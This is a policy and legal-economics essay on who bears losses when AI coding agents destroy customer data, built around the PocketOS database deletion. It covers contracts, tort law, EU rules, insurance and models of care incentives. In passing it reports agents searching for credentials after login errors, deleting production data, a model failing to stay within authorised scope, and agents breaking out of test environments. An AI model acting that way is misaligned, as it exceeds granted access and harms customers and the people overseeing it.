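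The PocketOS incident did not obviously hurt Cursor's sales either. SpaceX and Cursor's parent company tentatively agreed to a merger in the same month, and SpaceX went ahead with the purchase in June for $60 billion in stock, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to about $4 billion in the year before the purchase closed in August, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports. Demand for coding agents was rising so fast that Cursor could have lost some cautious customers and still grown. But a company that grows this much despite a public incident has little evidence that such incidents are expensive.

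Customers of a tool such as Cursor can easily leave a model developer by choosing another company's model from a menu. Leaving the tool is harder. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that a team's prompts, project rules, tests and workflows may work only with one model on one platform. When the model developer also makes the tool, a customer who loses confidence in the model usually has to change tools as well.

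Independent toolmakers strengthen the reputation argument because they make it easier to punish a model developer for failures. A toolmaker that sees thousands of sessions with several models can compare them better than most customers can, and it could change the default model for all its users if the current one performs badly for a month. This works only while the toolmaker has no model of its own to promote and can still get its rivals' models.

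### What the developers have done

In September 2026, OpenAI provided some of the best evidence for the reputation argument. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which is close to the failure that matters in a coding agent. OpenAI gave up or postponed sales because of the model's behaviour, before any customer had been harmed.

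Reputation was probably not OpenAI's only reason for holding back the model. Its agents had broken out of test environments and into Hugging Face in July, and the company was under unusual scrutiny at the time of the decision. It may also have feared lawsuits, new regulation or another attack from its own systems. The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model, but it doesn't show that one would do so over a failure that destroys a small company's database every few weeks.

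Anthropic's promotion of auto mode is also evidence for the argument, though weaker. When Anthropic made the mode a default in August, it stopped charging subscribers for the extra model use that the classifier adds. Anthropic took on that cost itself, which gave subscribers one less reason to turn the protection off.

But Anthropic had a commercial reason to promote auto mode even if it gave no thought to its reputation. The mode lets an agent run for hours without interruptions, which helps Anthropic sell more work. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests, though those users chose the mode themselves and may have been more productive anyway.

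Customers want this kind of autonomy. By June, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. The share of active command-line users who had written their own rule to allow such commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. More interruptions might prevent some disasters, but customers would notice the delays every day and almost never see the benefit. Anthropic's preference for the less strict version of its classifier fits this pattern.

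Competition can also outweigh a reputation for safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the company gave up this unconditional pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned much graver dangers than deleted databases, so the change is little direct evidence about coding agents. But it shows that a company known for its caution thought falling behind would be worse than breaking a prominent promise. Klein and Leffler's argument depends on future profits, and a developer has less reason to protect those profits if it expects to lose them to a faster rival.

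The order in which Anthropic rolled out auto mode also fits a company that looks after its own subscribers first. In August, the mode was still optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud platform. Anthropic planned to make it their default "in the coming month" and to stop charging them for the classifier. On 22 October, it added that Enterprise administrators would get an e-mail before the change, so the change had still not reached all of them. It gave no date for API customers.

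The delay is not strong evidence of neglect, because these customers could already turn the mode on and Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. A sudden new default could disrupt a large company's automated work. The lack of auto mode in third-party tools is a more important gap. If concern for its reputation were enough, Anthropic would have a strong reason to offer the classifier to every toolmaker that uses its models, since news reports about a disaster like the one at PocketOS can name Claude too.

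### When the supplier is also a competitor

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to the makers of coding tools such as Cursor, but also compete with them through Claude Code and Codex. This weakens their reason to help those companies prevent failures. Suppose a public failure in Cursor costs Anthropic $10 million if people blame Claude, but earns it $2 million if they blame Cursor and switch to Claude Code. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the failure costs Anthropic $4 million on average, while a failure in Claude Code costs the full $10 million. Anthropic still has a reason to prevent failures in Cursor, but it has more reason to spend money preventing them in Claude Code.

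Model developers have cut rivals off from their models, though none of the evidence shows that one has withheld a safeguard to hurt a rival. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking. AI Central attributes both decisions to Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems.

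OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access also affected a competitor, because Cursor's buyer, SpaceX, had already absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models. OpenAI set the cutoff for 12 November and said it would not provide future models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing a contract that Twitter had broken under Elon Musk and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models, a practice called distillation.

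This was a plausible reason, but OpenAI also had something to gain. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, so OpenAI would have given up only a small part of Cursor's business. By contrast, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

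OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI has not fully explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports an unconfirmed guess by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing.

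Customers kept their choice of models, but the dispute showed how much a toolmaker depends on its suppliers. A toolmaker that fears losing a popular model may hesitate to publish evidence that the model is dangerous, or to blame its supplier after an accident. Customers would then know less about which models fail, so reputation would give model developers less reason to prevent failures. Grok Build also has a new conflict of interest, because its owner would profit if customers moved from Claude or GPT to Grok.

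A supplier could also use its control over access to make tools safer. In August, OpenAI said it normally relied on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they used its models safely and within its terms. It could refuse to supply its models to a tool that let agents delete production data without a check. The December agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Those protections could cover distillation, customer safety or both, and the companies have not said whether Grok Build must check for destructive actions.

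## Who bears the loss under current contracts and laws?

The standard contracts between model developers, toolmakers and customers are public, and they leave nearly all of the loss with the customer when an agent destroys something. The customer could sue for negligence or over a defective product, but courts developed those rules mainly to cover injuries to people and damage to physical objects. A business that loses data or income has a much weaker claim in both the United States and the European Union.

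### The usual terms for coding tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 legal documents from nine providers of coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and Replit. It started from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants and used tools whose terms were publicly accessible in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses into four groups: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of customers' data, and delegation to automated systems. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

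All nine providers gave users rights in the code the tool produced and made them responsible for checking that it was correct, safe and lawful. Treude argues that this arrangement made sense when a tool only suggested code for a programmer to read. An agent can carry out many steps that nobody reads, yet the terms treat each step as the user's own.

The providers differed more in how they protected themselves. Replit and Cursor required users to indemnify them, which means covering their losses or legal costs. Replit's indemnity was broader, covering any loss it suffered as a result of a user's use. Cursor's applied to unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of other people's rights, and content that users submitted. Anthropic's consumer terms capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. They also listed "software manipulation" among the actions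 that users accept at their own risk.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer some business customers an indemnity, but only against claims that the model's output infringes someone else's intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features, and even a customer who left every safeguard on would get nothing if an agent deleted its database. The terms also make users responsible for what OpenAI's "agentic features" do on their behalf and for overseeing them, though they don't specify whether these features include Codex.

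Treude presents these findings as preliminary, and they concern what companies wrote, not what courts would enforce. The sample includes Anthropic's consumer terms but not its commercial ones, and the only Amazon document is a service-level agreement from 2023. The sample therefore omits most of the contracts that matter when one company builds a tool on another's model.

### What Cursor's customers agree to

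Anysphere has two standard contracts for Cursor, the *Master Services Agreement* for businesses and the *Terms of Service* for everyone else. PocketOS may have accepted different wording in April 2026, so the current versions show who would bear a similar loss today, not what Crane could have claimed.

Both contracts have a clause on "auto-code execution", a feature that runs the model's code without manual review. A customer who turns it on assumes all the risks, including data loss, and is solely responsible for "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring". Anysphere thus makes the customer responsible for both catching failures and bearing the losses, though the customer knows least about the model and the harness.

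If the customer approved each command by hand, this clause wouldn't apply, but others would. In June 2025, Anysphere changed its terms to warn of the model's errors and make users bear all the risks of its suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). That wording is still in the terms for customers without a business contract.

Business customers do get one useful promise, that the service will work substantially as Anysphere's documentation describes. If the documentation describes the guardrails that Crane cited and those guardrails fail, the customer might have a claim for breach of contract. A description on a marketing page might not count as documentation.

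Even a customer who won a claim against Anysphere would recover little. The contract excludes lost data, revenue and profits, "whether direct or indirect", and caps liability for other losses at the previous twelve months' fees. The cap does not apply if Anysphere was grossly negligent, but the exclusion of lost data has no such exception. Texas law governs the contract, and it generally defines gross negligence as ignoring an extreme risk that the company actually knew about, so proof that a guardrail had failed would not be enough to lift the cap.

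The agreement also makes customers responsible for backing up "Customer Data", which it defines as material the customer submits to Cursor. This clause may not cover a case like PocketOS, because a database at Railway that nobody had uploaded to Cursor might fall outside that definition.

Infrastructure providers are rewriting their contracts too. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* announced changes "to clarify shared responsibility" when an AI, including another company's AI, acts on a customer's account.

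### What toolmakers agree to

A toolmaker that has paid a customer might try to recover the money from the model developer, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give it little basis for this. Anthropic supplies the model "as is" and doesn't promise that its outputs are accurate or free of errors. The toolmaker must evaluate whether the outputs suit its product and arrange human review where appropriate. Anthropic defends toolmakers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims about deleted data.

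OpenAI gives slightly more in its May 2025 Services Agreement. It promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and it lifts its limits on liability for gross negligence. However, if a customer of a third-party tool sues OpenAI because a GPT model deleted the customer's files, the toolmaker has to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. This is because the same agreement requires the toolmaker to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the toolmaker's application. The usual limit on liability doesn't apply to this indemnity, so a small toolmaker could owe far more than it ever paid for the model. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which are undated and look older, contain the same indemnity.

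Anthropic asks the toolmaker for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to the toolmaker's inputs or data, or to use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. Anthropic could argue that every action a model takes relates to some input, but a court or arbitrator might find that reading too broad.

| Supplier's contract | Lost data | Most the supplier pays for other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, business customers | Excluded | Twelve months' fees, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
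| Anysphere, other customers | Not named, but indirect and "intangible" losses are excluded | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, toolmakers and other businesses | Excluded as an indirect loss | Twelve months' fees |
| OpenAI, toolmakers and other businesses (May 2025) | Not named, but indirect losses are excluded | Twelve months' fees, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |

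The table leaves out indemnities. The largest toolmakers probably negotiate their own contracts, as OpenAI's large partners normally do, so the public terms are a better guide to a start-up's position than to Anysphere's.

Customers of a first-party tool deal with only one company, but this doesn't get them more money. When a business uses Claude Code under the commercial terms, Anthropic still excludes liability for lost data and limits its liability to twelve months' fees.

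### Following a $200,000 loss

Suppose a company similar to PocketOS pays Anysphere $500 a month under the business agreement. Its agent, running Claude, deletes a database and causes a loss of $200,000, of which $150,000 is lost revenue and $50,000 is the cost of hiring people to rebuild the records.

If the company had turned on automatic execution, it would probably recover nothing. If it hadn't, and could prove that Anysphere broke a promise in its documentation, it could claim the $50,000 unless a court treated that as part of the lost data. The $150,000 would still be excluded. The limit would reduce the payment to $6,000, or 3% of the loss. Under Anysphere's other contract, the limit would be $3,000.

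Anysphere could then ask Anthropic for the $6,000. The limit on Anthropic's liability would hardly matter, since Anysphere's fees over twelve months must be far more than $6,000. But Anysphere would struggle to find a promise that Anthropic had broken. So the customer would bear at least $194,000, Anysphere at most $6,000, and Anthropic probably nothing.

A software company that has guaranteed its clients a working service may owe them compensation that it cannot pass on to its toolmaker. According to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), some of the rental firms had subscribed to PocketOS for five years, and Crane wrote that they "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

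California's Civil Code forbids companies to contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to clauses that only limit damages. California law governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, so the limit on damages in those terms would not protect the company if it harmed a customer on purpose. An accident caused by a model's rare misbehaviour would almost never count as fraud or wilful injury by the company.

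### Suing in tort

Under tort law, people can also sue companies they have no contract with. PocketOS might sue Anthropic this way, and a rental firm might sue Anysphere.

Negligence is the most obvious claim. The injured party has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The evidence that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care could be quite strong. Anthropic had logged cases in which an agent searched for other credentials after a login error, and by March 2026 it had a classifier with a rule against this. A claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have given toolmakers the same protection. Anthropic could reply that it didn't control Cursor's harness, Railway's tokens or PocketOS's backups.

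A product liability claim concerns the product's defects more than the company's conduct. Under a widely used American test, a product is defectively designed if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product unreasonably unsafe. Adding a classifier could count as such an alternative. But courts disagree about whether software is a product. Some treat it as a service, which leaves the claimant with a negligence claim.

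Component makers have a further defence. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, says that the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective. If Claude has an unreasonable tendency to use credentials that nobody gave it, Anthropic could be liable for a defective component. If Claude behaves well in most harnesses and badly in one, Anthropic would be liable only if it had helped to design that harness. A model developer that works closely with toolmakers on safety might therefore increase its own legal risk.

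One court has let a product liability claim proceed against the supplier of a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology behind the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the product liability claims, including the one against Google as a component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided who was liable.

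### The economic loss rule

The Florida case concerned a death. A deleted database usually causes only financial loss, and American courts often refuse to compensate that in tort. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer could not recover in tort the cost of turbines that had damaged only themselves, because buyers and sellers can divide that risk by contract. The case arose under maritime law, but most states have a similar economic loss rule.

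The rule has an exception for damage to other property. PocketOS could argue that the agent destroyed its database, which was separate from both Cursor and Claude. Courts have disagreed about whether data is property for this purpose, so the argument might fail. Even if the database counted as property, a court might still decide that the parties should have covered the risk of losing it in their contracts.

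The rental firms would have an even weaker claim, because the bookings they lost belonged to someone else's system. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a large gas leak lost income when thousands of residents moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no fair way to limit such liability. The same concern applies to an agent's mistake, which can affect a company's clients and their clients.

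Courts make exceptions for special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder whose delays had kept it closed, though the builder's contract was with the landlord. The work was specifically meant to benefit the restaurant. A company that fine-tuned a coding agent for one client might fall under this exception, but a model developer that sells the same model to everyone probably would not.

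If a court did allow the claim, the amount the model developer owed could depend heavily on the state. Suppose a jury assigns 30% of the fault for the $200,000 loss to the customer, 40% to the infrastructure provider, 20% to the toolmaker and 10% to the model developer. In California, the customer could collect the other companies' entire 70% share, $140,000, from the model developer, which would then have to seek contributions from the infrastructure provider and the toolmaker. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless it was more than half responsible, so the model developer would owe $20,000.

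The limits on liability in Anysphere's business agreement also protect its affiliates, and the agreement lists SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, as one of them. The disclaimer of warranties also covers independent model suppliers, but Anysphere gives enforceable rights only to its affiliates. On a plain reading, a customer who picks Grok in Cursor has agreed to limit what it can claim from SpaceXAI. A customer who picks Claude has made no such agreement with Anthropic, which would have to rely on the economic loss rule and its other defences in tort.

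### California's new law and a federal bill

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS could all be such defendants, depending on who sued whom.

The law creates no new right to compensation and does not change the economic loss rule. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than someone else. Anthropic could not defend itself by arguing that Claude had acted on its own initiative, but it could still argue that Railway should have delayed the deletion.

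Even without AB 316, few defendants would have won with the autonomy argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about a fare. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. AB 316 mainly saves claimants in California from having to rebut that argument.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would change much more, but Congress has not passed it. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. It lists financial injury among the harms it covers, which could help a business get past the economic loss rule. It would also stop developers from using their terms to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Companies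 that deploy someone else's system could be liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Lawyers would probably dispute whether writing a harness is a substantial modification.

### The new European rules on defective products

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 settles some of the questions that remain open in American law. Member states apply it through their national laws to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

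The definition of a component includes intangible items and any digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A model that a coding tool reaches over the internet seems to fit this definition. If a defective model makes the tool defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the toolmaker or the model developer. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 limit would have no effect.

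The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely. This would help a claimant who has to explain why a model did something it does only once in 100,000 sessions.

But almost none of this helps businesses, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes, even if the data was used privately too.

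Suppose a hobbyist in France asks a coding agent to organise her home computer, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. She could claim the cost of recovering them, and perhaps their financial value, though that may be small. If she had a free backup, the deletion would have caused her no material loss. A freelance photographer who lost a client's pictures in the same way could not claim for them under the directive, and neither could PocketOS or the rental firms for their data.

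European businesses therefore depend on national law and on their contracts. Anthropic's standard terms for them specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, with the same limits as for American customers. The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the AI Act requires model developers to disclose

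The EU's AI Act regulates how companies develop and supply AI, but it doesn't compensate people for losses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on their models. It must allow those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. At a minimum, it must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, the technical means of integrating it and information about its training data.

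The list doesn't include a rate of destructive actions or results from tests in other companies' harnesses. A toolmaker could argue that a known tendency to search for credentials is a limitation it needs to understand. The wording supports that argument, but a model developer might comply by including one general sentence about the need for human oversight.

If one of the most capable models poses what the Act defines as systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. These reports go to the authorities, so a toolmaker might never learn that the model it uses had caused an accident in a rival's product.

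Most coding tools fall outside the Act's high-risk class. That class covers AI for specific purposes, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and safety functions in critical infrastructure, and writing software isn't one of them. A tool that also rated programmers' performance for their employer could qualify, as could an agent that served as a safety component of an electricity network. For an ordinary coding agent, the Act doesn't require a check on destructive commands or a test of how often they occur.

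| Rule | Status | Effect for a business whose data an agent deletes |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence and product liability law | In force | Possible claim, often blocked by the economic loss rule |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Removes one defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Proposal | Could allow claims for financial injury |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No claim |
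| EU AI Act, documentation duty | In force | Toolmaker gets information; no compensation |

No court appears to have decided how these rules apply when a coding agent destroys a company's data. Press coverage of PocketOS doesn't mention a lawsuit, and Crane would have had much less to claim once the data was recovered. Other customers may have settled privately or gone to arbitration, which Anthropic and OpenAI both require and which usually leaves no public decision.

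### Does insurance cover it?

If a customer cannot recover its loss from a supplier, an ordinary American business liability policy is unlikely to cover it. These policies cover injuries and damage to tangible property that the business causes to others, and the standard wording excludes electronic data from the definition of tangible property. They were therefore unlikely to cover a deleted database even before insurers began to worry about AI.

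Insurers are adding explicit exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can use to remove cover for harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. A toolmaker whose policy contains that exclusion could lose cover for the main risk of its business.

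Cyber insurance is more likely to cover the loss, since many policies pay to restore data and replace lost income. But they often require a security breach or a system failure. The PocketOS agent used a valid token, so unless the policy also covered operating mistakes, an insurer could argue that it owed nothing because the deletion was neither.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies for AI errors. AIUC also offers insurance for the agents it certifies.

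Customers need to check whose loss such a policy covers. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others. In the example above, Anysphere owed its customer at most $6,000, so even a policy that insured Anysphere for $10 million would pay the customer no more than $6,000. To recover the other $194,000, the customer would need its own policy that covers lost data and income even when an agent used valid credentials.

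## How does the division of responsibility change the total risk?

A company that does not pay for a failure has less reason to prevent it. Contracts and laws that leave the loss with the customer may therefore make losses more common. Economists have studied this effect in accident law since the early 1970s.

In a hypothetical market, ten companies sell coding tools built on the same model. In each tool, the agent has a 10% chance each year of causing customers a $10 million loss. The model developer can retrain the model to cut that chance by 60%. Retraining costs the developer $300,000 a year, however many tools use the model. Each toolmaker can add a check to its harness, which costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance by 70%. The two fixes work independently, so the yearly chance in a tool with both is 10% × 0.4 × 0.3, or 1.2%.

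| Fixes in place | Yearly chance per tool | Losses, ten tools | Cost of fixes, ten tools | Total, ten tools | Total, one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $10m | $0 | $10m | $1m |
| Model only | 4% | $4m | $0.3m | $4.3m | $0.7m |
| Harness only | 3% | $3m | $1m | $4m | $0.4m |
| Both | 1.2% | $1.2m | $1.3m | $2.5m | $0.52m |

If only one tool used the model, the harness fix alone would be best, because adding the model fix would cost $300,000 and prevent only $180,000 of losses. With two or more tools, having both fixes is cheaper, because the model developer pays once to protect every tool.

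### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) argued in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that courts should make the loss fall on the party that was in the best position to work out which precautions were worth their cost and act on the answer, instead of trying to work this out themselves. Lawyers usually call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Because it pays for every failure, it has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would think of.

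*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* criticises the law on defective products at the time for leading to disputes about what counts as a defect, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the customer had used the product in an unexpected way. All of these disputes could arise over an agent that searches for credentials.

The test is harder to apply when two companies can each prevent part of the harm. In the example, the model fix prevents $20 of losses for every dollar spent and the harness fixes prevent $7, which suggests that the model developer should bear the loss. But if only one kind of fix were possible, the harness fixes would give the lower total, $4 million against $4.3 million, which suggests that the toolmakers should bear it. If a court made only one side bear the loss, the other might do nothing, and the total would then be at least $1.5 million above the best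 result.

The company that bears the loss can try to pay the other to help reduce it. If the toolmakers paid for all losses, the model fix would save each of them $180,000 a year, and they could fund it for $30,000 each. But each toolmaker would benefit even if only the other nine paid, so each has a reason not to contribute. If the model developer paid for all losses, it could require the harness fix as a condition of using the model and cover the cost itself, spending $100,000 per tool to save $280,000. This is probably easier to arrange than a cost-sharing agreement among ten rivals, because the developer already has a contract with every toolmaker. The developer would still need to verify that each check worked.

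A similar argument, in an article from the Cato Institute, is that carmakers should pay for crashes because they are best placed to reduce and insure the costs, while courts and drivers are poorly equipped to judge which precautions are worthwhile. The comparison fits first-party coding tools better than third-party ones, because a carmaker decides how the whole vehicle works, but a model developer does not write another company's harness.

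### When both sides can take precautions

Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, dealt with accidents that two parties can each help to prevent. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* credits him with the first formal economic model of this area of law. Suppose an injurer spends x on precautions and a victim spends y. The chance of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and an accident causes a loss of L. The best result for society is the one that minimises:

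x + y + p(x, y) × L

Each party should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, given what the other party is doing. The next step is to find out what the parties would actually do under a particular legal rule, and whether that would minimise the total.

The victim has no financial reason to be careful if the injurer always pays the whole loss, and the injurer has none if the victim always bears it. Brown showed that negligence rules can give both of them a reason. An injurer who takes reasonable care avoids liability, so the victim bears the loss and has a reason to be careful too.

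With a third-party coding tool, two companies may have contributed to a customer's loss. Landes and Posner discussed such cases in 1980, according to Golding's *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*. One possible rule would split every loss between the companies in fixed shares. In the ten-tool example, a toolmaker whose model already has its fix can prevent $280,000 of losses for $100,000, so it will pay for its own harness fix only if it bears at least 36% of the loss. If all the tools have their harness fixes, the model developer can prevent $1.8 million of losses for $300,000, so it needs to bear at least 17%.

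Any rule that gives the toolmakers between 36% and 83% of the loss would therefore produce both fixes. If they bore 30%, only the developer would act, and the total would be $4.3 million. If they bore 90%, only the toolmakers would act, and the total would be $4 million. The range is wide, so the law doesn't have to set the shares exactly, but this holds only if every company can pay its share.

### Companies that cannot pay

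Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they don't have enough money to pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the motive to prevent accidents. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because they can't pay more than that.

In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises x + p(x) × L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and L is the loss. An injurer that cares only about its average costs, and whose assets, y, are smaller than L, will instead minimise x + p(x) × y. If its assets are small enough, it will take no care.

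Suppose one of the ten toolmakers has $500,000 in assets and is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for a loss however careful it was. The harness fix would lower its yearly chance of losing everything from 10% to 3%. This saves it 7% of $500,000, or $35,000, so it will not spend $100,000 on the fix, even though the fix would have saved customers $700,000. If the toolmaker pays for the fix in cash, it has only $400,000 left to lose, which raises its saving to $38,000. A toolmaker needs about $1.4 million in assets before the fix is worth buying.

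A limit on liability in a contract has the same effect, even on a rich company. In the earlier example based on Anysphere's business terms, the limit was $6,000. If that were all a toolmaker could owe, the harness fix would save it $420 a year in liability.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court treated the harness fix as reasonable care, buying it would remove the toolmaker's expected liability of $50,000. That saving is still too small to justify the fix for a company with $500,000 in assets, but the saving for a company with just over $1 million would be large enough. Economists disagree about how widely this advantage holds. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does.

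A rich company may also escape payment because nobody traces the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from a lack of money, though earlier writers had tended to treat the two as the same. Suppose a toolmaker has $20 million, but customers can prove its responsibility for only one loss in ten. The harness fix saves it only $70,000 a year, so it will skip the fix even though it could pay for any loss in full. Rare failures in coding agents are likely to cause this problem, since customers often lack the session records.

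Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance. Small companies have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. If the toolmaker with $500,000 bought $10 million of cover, 95% of its premium would go towards losses it could not have paid itself.

With compulsory insurance at a fair price, the premium would be $1 million a year without the harness fix and $300,000 with it. The toolmaker would buy the fix to save $700,000 a year. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the fix is in place and works. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and the toolmaker loses even its original $35,000 incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about insurers that cannot observe care, and warns that such requirements may also shut out companies with few assets.

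Perhaps some of those companies should close. A tool that earns $300,000 a year before these costs and causes $1 million of expected losses is profitable to an owner who can lose only $500,000, but it does more harm than good. If both fixes were in place, the fair premium would fall to $120,000. The toolmaker would then pay $220,000 a year for the premium and the harness fix, and the tool might be worth keeping.

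Another remedy is to make a richer company liable as well. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if that company has enough assets and can influence what the poorer one does. A model developer that can refuse to supply an unsafe tool may meet both conditions.

### How one company's care can weaken the other's motive

Suppose the model developer pays nothing for customers' losses but worries about its reputation. Without any fixes, the ten tools have one incident a year on average. The model fix would prevent 0.6 incidents a year, so the developer will buy the fix if each incident costs it more than $500,000 in lost business.

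If every tool already has its harness fix, there are 0.3 incidents a year on average, and the model fix would prevent only 0.18 of them. The model developer would pay for the fix only if each incident cost it at least about $1.67 million. But the fix would still save customers $1.8 million a year.

The developer's care can weaken the toolmakers' motive in the same way. For a toolmaker with $2 million in assets, the harness fix cuts expected liability by $140,000 if the developer hasn't fixed the model, which is more than the harness fix costs. Once the developer has fixed the model, the harness fix saves the toolmaker only $56,000, which is less than it costs, so the toolmaker will drop it.

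The table below shows what happens when ten such toolmakers depend on a developer that loses $1 million of business per incident. The last column includes customers' losses and the cost of the fixes, but not the developer's lost business, much of which would go to its rivals.

| Fixes in place | Yearly cost to the developer | Yearly cost to each toolmaker | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1m | $200,000 | $10m |
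| Model only | $700,000 | $80,000 | $4.3m |
| Harness only | $300,000 | $160,000 | $4m |
| Both | $420,000 | $124,000 | $2.5m |

Neither side wants to pay for its own fix if the other has paid. The model developer acts first, because it has to train the model before anyone can build on it. If it fixes the model, the application developers will drop their checks, and its yearly cost will be $700,000. If it doesn't, it can expect them to protect themselves, and it will lose only $300,000 a year in business, so it leaves the model as it is.

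If the developer fixed the model anyway, customers would be slightly worse off, because the toolmakers would stop checking and the yearly chance of a loss in each tool would rise from 3% to 4%.

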